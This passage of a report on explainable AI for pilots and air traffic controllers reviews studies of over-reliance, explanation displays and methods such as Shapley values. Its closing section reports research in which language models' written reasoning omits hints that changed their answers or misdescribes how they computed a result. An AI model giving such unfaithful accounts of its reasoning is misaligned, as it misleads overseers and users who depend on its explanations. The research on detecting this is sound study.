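This is strong for a study with professional pilots, but eight people per group is very few. The increase was statistically significant in a one-sided test, yet the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.92, which would mean no increase, to 39. Four pilots with the continuous highlights and three with both kinds of support also made the mistake, but neither increase was significant.

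The pilots over-relied on the system even without a deadline, so more time alone would not have prevented this. The highlights gave true reasons for the ranking but didn't help with a factor it left out, and they may have made the comparison look more complete than it was. However, no group got recommendations without highlights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

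An explanation can mislead through emphasis even when each fact in it is correct. The group with highlights but no recommendations saw slightly wet runways marked in red, including Berlin's. Many pilots who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, although they judged the runway safe. One of them said, "That's why I looked a bit at Hanover". Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the wet runway, and seven of the eight chose Berlin.

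Research in other fields has reached similar conclusions. According to the review in *Beyond Recommendations*, explanations often lead people, including experts, to trust a system blindly, though one experiment found that they can reduce over-reliance in certain conditions. Most of this research used simple tasks and people with no special training, so it is weak evidence of how explanations would affect a pilot choosing an airport. Showing people how confident a model is has worked better, as long as the model is not often confident and wrong.

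Over-reliance may also get worse with use. Zhang and Reicherts report that in one experiment, people relied increasingly on wrong recommendations as they gained experience. Tiredness doesn't fully explain this, because it happened even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period. In two other experiments, people judged easy recommendations fairly well but depended much more on the machine when decisions were hard. The pilots in these studies used a diversion adviser for an afternoon, whereas an airline pilot might use one for years before it gave bad advice in a difficult case.

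### Reading before the emergency

When the same 32 pilots faced an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, those with any of the three kinds of support decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table. The smallest of these differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than those given only highlights, because they still had to check the recommendation, and the checking used up the time they had gained.

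In the most urgent scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. Pilots who had seen the highlights during normal flight and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots who received only the recommendation, although this difference also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pilots who had seen the highlights had done much of their reading and judging before the emergency began. Many had already picked Casablanca in case they needed to land quickly, and the system's recommendation confirmed that choice.

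Preparation helped less when the plans no longer fit the situation. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and the options had changed. When Hamburg closed, pilots needed a convenient airport near the destination, so their plans for a quick landing were no use. They were in no hurry, and the four groups took about equally long.

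This result only partly supports each side of the debate. The pilots who decided fastest used information about the reasons for a choice, as advocates of explanation would want, but they had learned it beforehand and already expected the recommendation when it came.

### What pilots ask for

Pilots usually say they like explanations, as all 12 did in Ho and colleagues' study. But in the diversion study, only three pilots asked why the system had made a particular recommendation, while seventeen asked exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. A pilot who knows what a figure leaves out knows what to check, and stating what it leaves out takes less time than explaining how a formula weighs a dozen criteria.

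The pilots Zhang and Reicherts' group interviewed also worried less about opaque AI than about AI that failed to cope with a complex situation and gave them extra work when they were already busy. An explanation display could add to that work.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is trying to limit the effort pilots need to understand its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which rates airports during emergencies. The system shows pilots short pieces of information from its calculations, and they use their own knowledge to work out why an airport scored well, without having to understand the algorithm. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes a trial in which seven airline pilots used the system in five simulated emergencies. The pilots agreed that it helped them choose an airport, and generally said they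 understood the information.

Some pilots misunderstood the display. Small green and red arrows showed whether a factor was important to the rating, but several pilots thought they showed trends, such as the wind rising or falling. Pilots also disagreed about what red meant. Some thought it marked a value outside the aircraft's limits, which would rule the airport out. Others thought it marked a value that the system merely rated as bad, which would leave the airport available as an option.

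A pilot who makes this mistake will still say they understood the display, so designers need to ask pilots what a symbol means as well as whether it is clear. The trial had no comparison group, and its purpose was to improve the design. In 2024, Würfel and Flemisch were still planning to measure how well crews decide with and without the system.

### When only seconds remain

When a pilot has only a few seconds, the automation can show its next action instead of its reasons. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, built such a system for a cockpit in which one of the two pilots is incapacitated. When an engine's oil gets too hot, the system works through the shutdown checklist on its own. It shows finished items in green and upcoming ones in amber. The current item is white, with a countdown of five to ten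 seconds during which the pilot can cancel it.

This display gives no reasons, and in most cases pilots don't need them because they already know the checklist and why each item is on it. They only have to compare the next line with what they expect, for instance by checking that the system is about to throttle back the correct engine. The system follows a script, so the next line always shows what it will do. A learned controller has no checklist to display, so software would have to predict its next action by simulation.

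The countdown also shows the pilot how much time they have to judge, because the automation waits until it ends. But if a checklist had ten items and the system paused for ten seconds before each one, the pauses alone would take 100 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for high oil temperature in cruise, but not for avoiding a collision.

Four professional pilots tried the system in a simulator. They disliked a version with a voice that narrated each action, mainly because it could drown out other sounds and hold up urgent tasks. A spoken explanation takes time to understand, and it can also delay a pilot who doesn't want to hear it. The pilots also thought that cutting off an engine with its master switch was too serious to leave to the system alone. They wanted it to involve the pilot before any action that would affect the flight's operation.

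These opinions are useful to designers, but they come from four people who had also helped define the system's tasks. Saunders and colleagues also didn't set out to compare showing pilots the next action with showing them a reason. A fair test would give two groups of pilots the same ten seconds to respond, with one group reading "Next: engine 1 thrust to idle" and the other "Engine 1 oil too hot". On some runs the system would be about to throttle back the wrong engine, and the researchers would count how many pilots stopped it. The first message would probably work better when the action itself was wrong, because pilots could see the wrong engine number. If the system had instead responded correctly to a false sensor reading, the second might work better, because pilots would know which reading to check.

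### Explanations before the flight

Pilots have far more time on the ground to study an automated adviser, and they could learn its rules there if a trained model had rules that people could read. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, looked for such a model as part of the DLR project. They trained three kinds of model to pick the airport that pilots would prefer, using a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios.

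The rules that were easiest to read were also the least accurate. These if-then rules set an upper and a lower limit for each input, and they matched the preferred airport 78% of the time. A neural network matched it 82% of the time. The best model, at 86%, also used rules, but each one applied inside a tilted, curved region that combined many inputs, which is hard for a person to picture.

Even the simple rules would be slow to read in flight. Each decision involved seven factors for each of three airports, so a rule could contain up to 21 ranges. At one second per range, a pilot would need up to 21 seconds to read one rule. Pilots could learn a few common rules in training, but knowing them would have to help pilots catch enough extra errors to make up for using a less accurate model. If pilots caught half of the curved model's 14 mismatches per 100 decisions, seven would remain. The simple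 rules would produce 22 mismatches, so pilots would have to catch 15 to leave the same number.

These accuracy figures rest on a survey of only 36 airports, and the 7,140 cases used for training and testing equal the number of ways to choose three of them. The test cases therefore included airports that also appeared in training. The researchers labelled the new cases with a formula based on their similarity to the original 12 scenarios, so a "correct" answer is the formula's estimate of what pilots prefer, which may not be the safest landing. Quintero Guzman and colleagues did not test whether pilots could learn or use the rules.

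Pilots may not use what they are told about a system beforehand. Before the scenarios in *Beyond Recommendations*, the researchers told every pilot, in general terms, that the AI ignored anything not shown in its table. Traffic was not in the table, yet six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without thinking of traffic. A reminder beside the recommendation, such as "Traffic not included", would take about a second to read, which is short enough even for an urgent diversion. Researchers could easily add one to a repeat of the experiment.

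## Do explanations help air traffic controllers?

A pilot choosing a diversion airport has one aircraft to think about, while a controller in a busy sector (a block of airspace) may have dozens, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. Every pair of aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, though most never come close to each other.

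Controllers usually get more warning than a pilot in an emergency. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close the gap by 15 miles a minute, so eight minutes before they meet they are 120 miles apart. But the controller has to divide those minutes among all the traffic. A controller who checks each of 20 aircraft once a minute has three seconds for each, so a ten-second explanation uses the time for more than three of them.

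The controller also has to remember what comes next. An aircraft that turns left to pass behind another must later turn back towards its route, and until then no other traffic can use the space it needs. If automation gives the first instruction, the controller has to know the rest of the plan. A display could draw that plan, so controllers might not need to be given reasons as well.

### Project Bluebird's two agents

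Project Bluebird is developing software agents that propose *clearances*, instructions to change heading or level. Its partners are the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents handle a simulated sector.

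Neither agent was learned. Hawk follows rules and works out one clearance at a time. Falcon is an optimiser that searches for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, identifies the aircraft in the way, then the aircraft that affect those, and calculates plans for the whole group together.

With both agents, the screen marked the "relevant aircraft", meaning those that limit what a selected aircraft can safely do, and listed recent clearances. With Falcon, it also showed the planned paths. On Chen's scale, the relevant aircraft count as reasoning (Level 2) and the planned paths as a forecast (Level 3).

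The markings helped controllers see that Hawk had a bad reason for treating a slow aircraft as relevant. Its reason was that a faster aircraft was behind the slow one, but the controllers pointed out that "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed, a ten-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to five miles.

The markings didn't help with another aircraft, AKK8. Hawk kept it on assigned headings when the controllers thought it could go back to navigating for itself, and they said, "we don't understand why it's still being vectored". Hawk had no plan beyond the next clearance, so it had no planned path to show them.

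Falcon had complete plans, and the controllers saw the benefit, but one said of its display that "it is a lot to interpret". They found Hawk easier to follow. The two agents differed in both behaviour and display, so Hawk may have been easier because its decisions were simpler or because its display showed less.

The controllers judged both agents by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and the agents often fell short. One controller grew "a lot more negative" each time an agent failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues concluded that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if it doesn't control traffic as a professional would.

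These findings are preliminary and qualitative, and the paper doesn't give the number of controllers. The controllers commented on the explanations, but none of them worked without explanations for comparison. The researchers also didn't measure whether the displays helped controllers predict clearances or catch errors.

### Rejecting one's own solution

If controllers judge automation by what they would have done, matching their choices might win them over better than explaining. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a direct test of this with 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland. They first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Two weeks later they faced the same conflicts, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points. This time an "automated" adviser proposed a solution, and the controllers had 15 seconds to respond.

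Half the time the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and half the time it was a colleague's different but workable one. No conflict-solving software generated it. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but they still rejected about a quarter of them.

TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections out of 256. But Westin describes eight such replays for each of the 16 controllers, or 128 in total, so 256 may cover both kinds of advice. The share of rejections is therefore more reliable than the count.

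Controllers don't have to be very inconsistent to produce that figure. Suppose a controller chooses a favourite solution with probability *p* and one alternative the rest of the time, and rejects any advice that differs from today's choice. The chance that two choices match is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is 75% when *p* is about 85%. So a controller who picks the favourite 85% of the time would still reject a quarter of their own past solutions. A learned system that copied this controller perfectly would meet the same resistance.

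Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the cause by studying 14 Swedish controllers. Ten solved a repeated conflict consistently all four times by at least one definition of consistency, such as always sending one aircraft behind the other. But only three always turned the same aircraft in the same direction. The controllers were more consistent in their general approach than in their specific instructions, which an adviser has to get right.

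Five experienced controllers also received the same kinds of advice, labelled as coming from either a person or automation. They accepted 19 of 20 proposals, including some they admitted they disagreed with, so the test could not show whether they were biased against machines.

The third test came closest to testing explanation. Nine trainees used two versions of a diagram showing which headings and speeds would cause a conflict. They thought the fuller version made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with both. The diagram showed the traffic around the aircraft but not why the adviser preferred one safe heading to another, so the test did not measure the effect of giving reasons.

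### Matching and explaining together

The EU-funded MAHALO project varied both the personalization and the transparency of automated advice to controllers at once. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Parts of the advisory system were learned, which makes the study unusually relevant to this report.

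The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an agent that did the routine work and proposed a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The turn came from one of three models:

- The *personal* model matched the individual controller. The researchers had wanted to train a network for each person, but had too little data, so they built these models from patterns in each controller's choices.
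- The *group* model was a neural network trained on the whole group's choices, using 720 solutions for the Italian version and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
- The *optimised* model ignored controllers' preferences. Reinforcement learning adjusted the settings of a conventional separation method to keep aircraft apart with little extra distance.

There were also three displays. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict. The third also had a text explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Each controller tried all nine combinations on two conflicts.

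The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no significant main effect of transparency, and controllers tended to respond less well when given more explanation. They suggest that the fuller displays helped controllers notice when a solution used a different separation from the one they preferred.

The controllers' changes to the advice support this. In one Italian conflict, the optimised solution aimed for a separation of 7.7 miles. With the fullest display, controllers who usually left about that much space changed the proposed separation by a median of zero, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. So a low acceptance rate can mean that an explanation worked by showing controllers what they were being asked to accept. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency should aim at understanding, whether or not the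 controller agrees.

However, explanations had little room to improve understanding in the Swedish simulations. Controllers rated how strongly they agreed that they could understand why the system suggested a solution. When a personal solution came with only the heading line, at least three quarters of the ratings were 5 or 6 out of 6. Controllers may not need an explanation for a turn that resembles their own.

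Matching had mixed results too. In one Italian conflict, controllers agreed more with the optimised solution than with the one meant to match them. In one Swedish conflict, controllers agreed least with the optimised solution. The optimised solution had changed between the two countries, from an early turn with a small margin to a late turn with a large one. Each personal model also relied on only six examples per conflict.

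MAHALO tested explanations only for advice intended to be safe, so its results can't show whether the explanatory text would help a controller catch a dangerous solution. In the earlier calculation of benefits and drawbacks, most of an explanation's value comes from catching such solutions.

### The solution with nothing added

The ARTIMATION project compared explanations more directly. In *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) showed nine experts solutions from a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting, altering and combining them. The algorithm was not learned. The project called its simplest display a "black box". The second display added a heat map of the safe and dangerous paths the algorithm had explored. The third was a storyboard that showed the solution in steps,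 sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller delayed.

The experts rated each display from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
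| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

Eight of the nine experts preferred solutions without explanations. The explanations made the solutions harder to read and didn't give the experts a stronger sense of why the algorithm had chosen them. Confidence was slightly higher with explanations, but a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points among nine people is weak evidence.

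One expert predicted that controllers doing real work would have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool"; the simulation gave them longer. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe a validation with 21 experts and students in which each display stayed up for 30 to 60 seconds. Its rating tables repeat the figures above, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are "not always necessary" and may be more useful in training. Two controllers warned that trainees who used such a tool too early might copy it before developing their own approach.

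Despite its name, the "black box" also showed every aircraft's new path, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The experts preferred a complete plan to a plan with extra material, so their preference is not evidence for a bare instruction such as "turn left 15 degrees".

### When there is time to read

Explanations work better when the traffic is static. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) showed ten participants the limits and choices behind a conventional route-planning algorithm, in increasing detail. He tested their understanding with questions about the algorithm's decisions and also measured how well they thought they understood it. Both improved significantly with more detail. The traffic situations were all static, and Berning left time-critical ones for later research.

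The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership, reports that its TAPAS project helped confirm that explainability is key to developing trust. That evidence came from flow management, where staff balance expected traffic against airspace capacity. They usually work further ahead than a controller separating two aircraft, so they have more time to consider explanations.

### A runway assistant and a digital colleague

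At Alicante airport, the HAIKU project has tried to fit explanations to the time available. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. A trained model estimates when each arrival will land, and an optimiser finds the order that minimises the total time the runway is in use. Hand-written rules produce the text of the explanations.

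The explanations have four levels. Controllers should be able to take in the first, a traffic overview, in under five seconds; the second, the immediate explanation for a change, in under ten seconds; and the third, the data behind that explanation, in under a minute. The fourth, a log of changes for debriefing, takes up to five minutes. If a tower received 30 changes an hour, reading the second level each time would take at most five minutes of that hour, and reading the third could take up to 30 minutes.

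In practice, the second level mainly shows when an aircraft should use the runway and, after a change, its new place in the order. This is a forecast, and it doesn't explain to the controller why the trained model expects the aircraft to land at that time. If the model's forecast is wrong by two minutes, the text will contain the same error.

The team had held only early sessions with simple prototypes and was planning a final validation for the end of 2025. It used controllers' comments to shape the design and removed levels that controllers didn't need, but the sessions did not test whether the explanations improved decisions.

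DLR's digital controller, DIRC, takes over some tasks instead of only advising, and agrees with a human controller on who does what. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations, the pair handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and that the aim is to let one person run a sector.

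A quarter more aircraft adds more than a quarter to the difficulty, because going from 20 to 25 raises the number of pairs of aircraft from 190 to 300. But DLR reports no test of explanation, so we can't tell from the result whether the controllers needed reasons, a plan or only a sensible division of work. DLR's announcement also doesn't specify which parts of DIRC are trained, or include results for people handling the same traffic alone.

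The project's own research suggests that shared plans matter. Gerdes, Bruder and Jameel (2024), in *Situation Awareness and Measurement of Complexity for a Digital Controller*, start from the premise that a digital controller needs the same understanding of present and future traffic as its human partner. The human controller needs that understanding too, because DIRC may be about to climb an aircraft to a level that the human has just assigned to another.

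### When a plan can replace a reason

Much of what these projects call explanation is a fuller description of the plan. MAHALO's text included the intended separation, and Alicante's gives a runway time. Controllers can check such a plan when everything they need to judge it is on the screen. If the display shows an aircraft turning left, passing seven miles behind another and rejoining its route four minutes later, the controller can see whether the plan is safe and whether it interferes with other traffic. Knowing which inputs most influenced the network would add little to that check.

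Controllers need more than the plan itself when it depends on something they can't see. Suppose an aircraft must climb 4,000 feet in the three minutes before it crosses another's path. The software assumes a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, so the path on the screen looks safe. But the aircraft is heavy and can climb at only 1,000, so it will need four minutes. A controller who reads "assumes 2,000 feet per minute" might catch the error.

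A drawn path also shows only what will happen if nothing changes, not whether the software will keep to it when a third aircraft arrives. With a short condition, such as "hold heading until clear of traffic ahead", the controller knows when the instruction will end. Such a condition might have settled the controllers' confusion about AKK8, if Hawk really worked that way.

So the most useful reasons for controllers are probably assumptions and conditions they can read in a second or two. Even these could clutter the screen if software attached them to every aircraft, as Falcon's plans did. A designer could show them only for the aircraft the controller selects, but the controller would have to suspect a problem to know which one to select.

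### A comparison under heavy traffic

Researchers could test whether a plan is more useful with a reason by giving licensed controllers the same learned adviser with four displays: the next instruction alone, the next instruction with a reason, the full plan alone, and the full plan with a reason. Traffic would run at 100% and 125% of the sector's declared capacity. Some advice would be wrong, including plans that look safe only because the software uses the wrong climb rate and plans that solve one conflict but create another ten minutes later.

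The researchers would count the errors controllers caught, the good advice they rejected, and the events they missed elsewhere in the sector while reading. They would also include a forward simulation test. On some runs they would switch the adviser off, so that the controller had to carry on with the adviser's half-finished plans.

Such a trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of catching errors, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each display needs roughly

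*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

wrong proposals. If controllers caught 60% with one display and 80% with another, *n* would be about 78. Twenty controllers would then each have to face four errors per display, or 16 in all. If 5% of proposals were wrong and one arrived every two minutes, that would take each controller almost 11 hours at the higher traffic level alone. More frequent errors would shorten the trial but would also make the controllers more suspicious than they would be at work.

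If controllers who saw only the plan caught as many errors as those who also saw the reasons for it, designers could leave the reasons out of the display and cover them in training. If the reasons helped in normal traffic but caused controllers to miss other events at 125% of normal traffic, the display should show them only when the controller asks. If the reasons helped most when the adviser's plan was based on a false assumption, designers should show the plan's assumptions even in heavy traffic, and remove something else from the screen to make room.

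## Are the explanations true to the controller?

A message such as "assumes 2,000 feet per minute" helps the person reading it only if the software used that figure. For a trained network, such a message usually comes from a post-hoc explanation method, which can be wrong.

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two kinds of unfaithful explanation, those that give a reason that played no part and those that leave out one that mattered. A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision. For the landing system that relied on a row of hangars, a faithful explanation would highlight the hangars, even though one that falsely highlighted the runway markings would look better.

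### Six ways to produce an explanation

The times below are rough. They assume a network with 20 inputs that takes one millisecond to run, on a computer that does one run at a time.

| Method | Question it addresses | Computing time | Does it help predict the next action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which inputs would change the output most if they changed slightly? | A few milliseconds | Only for very small changes |
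| Shapley values | How much did each input contribute, compared with a reference case? | 17 minutes if exact, seconds if approximate | No |
| Local surrogate model | What simple formula matches the network near this situation? | About a second for 1,000 runs | In similar situations |
| Counterfactual | What small change would have led to a different output? | About a second for 1,000 runs | Yes, for that one change |
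| Reward decomposition | Which goals favoured this action over another? | Almost none, because the controller already has the scores | Only through trends in the scores |
| Language model's reasons | What reasons does the model give? | A second for a sentence, much longer for full reasoning | Only if the text states a true plan or condition |

A saliency map for a camera system colours each pixel by the size of ∂*u*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output *u* changes with that pixel. The map is fast to compute because the network's training software can already calculate this rate.

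To build a local surrogate, software makes many copies of the current inputs with small random changes, runs the network on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, such as *u* ≈ *c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂. The best-known version, LIME, gives most weight to the copies closest to the real situation. Someone has to choose the size of the random changes, and if they are too large, the formula can smooth over a sudden switch, such as a collision-avoidance network changing its advice from "climb" to "descend" at a certain height.

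A counterfactual comes from a search for the inputs *x*′ that minimise

distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

A diversion adviser might display "Would choose Lyon with crosswind below 25 knots". Software can confirm this by running the network on the changed inputs, and the pilot gets a condition to watch for. But several changes might have led to Lyon, and the mathematically smallest one may be useless to a pilot, such as a runway 100 metres longer.

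Explanations must be computed quickly because a controller may act many times a second. In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026), the researchers used a second network to estimate Shapley values, because calculating approximate values at every control step would have taken a very large amount of computation. A cockpit display could do the same, but engineers would then have to check the second network as well.

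### What Shapley values leave out

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a learned controller sets the bank angle from two inputs: the aircraft's distance from its track and the crosswind. Engineers run it with and without each input:

| Inputs | Bank command |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0° |
| Track error alone | 6° |
| Wind alone | 2° |
| Both | 12° |

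If track error comes first, it adds 6 degrees. If it comes second, it adds 10 degrees, raising the command from 2 to 12. Its Shapley value is the average, 8. Wind adds 2 degrees if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the 12 degrees the controller commanded.

With 20 inputs, there are about a million combinations to run. "Without wind" also needs a definition. The formula in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a separate model trained without the missing input. In practice, software usually keeps the same model and replaces the missing input with reference values, so the shares can change with the choice of reference.

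If the wind stopped, the bank would fall to 6 degrees, not the 8 a pilot might expect after reading "track error 8°, wind 4°". This is because the two inputs reinforce each other and the method splits their joint effect between them.

The shares are even less help if the wind shifts to the other side. Let *t* and *w* be the track error and wind as multiples of their present values, and compare two controllers:

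*u* = 6*t* + 2*w* + 4*tw*

*u* = 6*t* + 2*w*² + 4*tw*²

Both controllers produce the four commands in the table, so both have shares of 8 and 4. But if the wind reverses at the same strength (*w* = −1), the first controller commands 0 degrees and the second still commands 12. The second controller ignores which side the wind is on, a serious fault that can't be detected from the shares, even though they are correctly calculated.

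### Learned flight controllers that researchers have explained

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) examined a trained controller in a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet. The TU Delft study used SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values. The controller had to follow a changing pitch rate close to the stall, or a changing roll rate while the aircraft flew partly sideways. It kept adjusting its weights in flight, but SHAP assumes fixed weights, so the study analysed periods in which no weight varied by more than 10% of the largest weight.

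The SHAP values formed almost straight lines when plotted against the inputs. This suggested that the controller had learned a simple rule in which each control surface moves in proportion to each input. To test this explanation, a second controller was built from those lines and given the recorded flight data, and its commands were compared with the real ones.

The ailerons and rudder matched closely, but the elevator did not. In the slower pitch manoeuvre, the rebuilt controller missed part of the elevator's back-and-forth movement. Small changes in the weights made a single explanation wrong for much of the period. Dividing one 20-second cycle into six parts and explaining each separately improved the match, but each explanation then covered only about three seconds, which is hardly enough time for a pilot to read it.

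The explanations were written for researchers and control engineers, and no pilots used them. An engineer could still learn from them that the controller seemed to neglect the aircraft's yaw rate, which its training reward had left out. The paper warns that this neglect could eventually cause problems.

Lemos (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, used the same type of aircraft with the method that Anderson and colleagues had tried on game players. Twenty times a second, the controller either left the elevator alone or moved it by 0.1 degrees up or down. Separate networks estimated how well each action would serve three goals: following a target pitch angle, keeping passengers comfortable and staying above 1,900 metres. For each goal *c*, the explanation compares the chosen action *a*₁ with an alternative *a*₂:

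Δ*c* = *Q*c(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*c(*s*, *a*₂).

A positive value means the goal favoured the chosen action. In one test, the target pitch angle would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 metres. At 18.6 seconds, the controller left the elevator alone, mainly to follow the target, while the altitude goal slightly favoured pulling up. At 20.6 seconds, the altitude goal outweighed the target and the controller began to pull up. So the reason for the first action gave little warning of a different action two seconds later. A display showing the altitude score growing might have given more warning.

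These explanations are faithful in an important respect, because the controller picks the action with the highest total of these scores. But the scores can be wrong. In another test, the comfort score determined an action although the ride was well within the comfort limits. The explanation accurately showed this bad reason, which helped Lemos trace small errors in following the target. An otherwise similar controller without separate scores made the same kind of errors but did not show what caused them. The two performed about equally well over 25 training runs, though the version with explanations took almost three times as long to train. Lemos did not test the explanations on pilots but recommended that later research do so.

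*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) presents SHAP values for a drone as pictures and short texts that non-experts can read, and claims that the system can produce them in real time. Its example text, "slow down, maintain the altitude and turn right", describes the action rather than the reason for it, though a supervisor may need to know the action first. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, combines SHAP and saliency maps with heat maps of the agents' actions. A heat map of actions can show what an agent would do in many situations at once, so it is more directly useful for predicting the agent's behavior than a ranking of inputs.

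### Testing the explanation methods

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the saliency map again. The random network hasn't learned to recognise a runway, so if its map looks much the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. A second check compares the trained network's map with that of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

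*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the attribution maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Such a map might outline a runway neatly just because runways have sharp edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of this check depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. The researchers therefore put several objects in each picture and trained networks to respond to one of them, so they knew what a correct map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check.

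Different methods can also explain the same model differently. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that their explanations often conflicted. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve them.

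For example, at the present inputs, the second bank-angle controller's command changes at a rate of 12 for wind and 10 for track error, so a saliency method ranks wind first, while Shapley values rank track error first. Both calculations are right, but they measure different things, and designers need to decide which of these pilots want to know before choosing a method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would make a display more consistent, but methods that agree can still miss the same fault.

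A more direct test is to remove the supposed cause and see what changes. To explain an image classifier, Geng and colleagues blur a region of the picture and count that region as evidence for an internal feature only if the blurring switches the feature off. Engineers could blur the hangars in the landing system's images and see whether its estimate of the runway's position changes. They would also have to blur other regions of the same size for comparison, because a network may react to the blur itself if its training images had none like it.

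### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can describe another controller's decision, but its description can be no more accurate than the data it receives. When the model gives the advice itself, it can write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people should make further checks before treating this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. They found that 14 of 37 recent papers on autonomous systems relied on chains of thought to interpret the model.

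In one example, a model added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal calculations found that it partly used something like a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

Most tests of whether explanations are faithful use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint such as "the answer is C". Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, they count how often the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

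The more recent *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family mattered more than model size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. This is a problem for a cockpit display that shows only the final answer to save reading time.

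These figures are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. The questions also came from academic tests, not flight decisions. But the results show that an applicant can't assume a language model's reasons are true just because they are clear and detailed.

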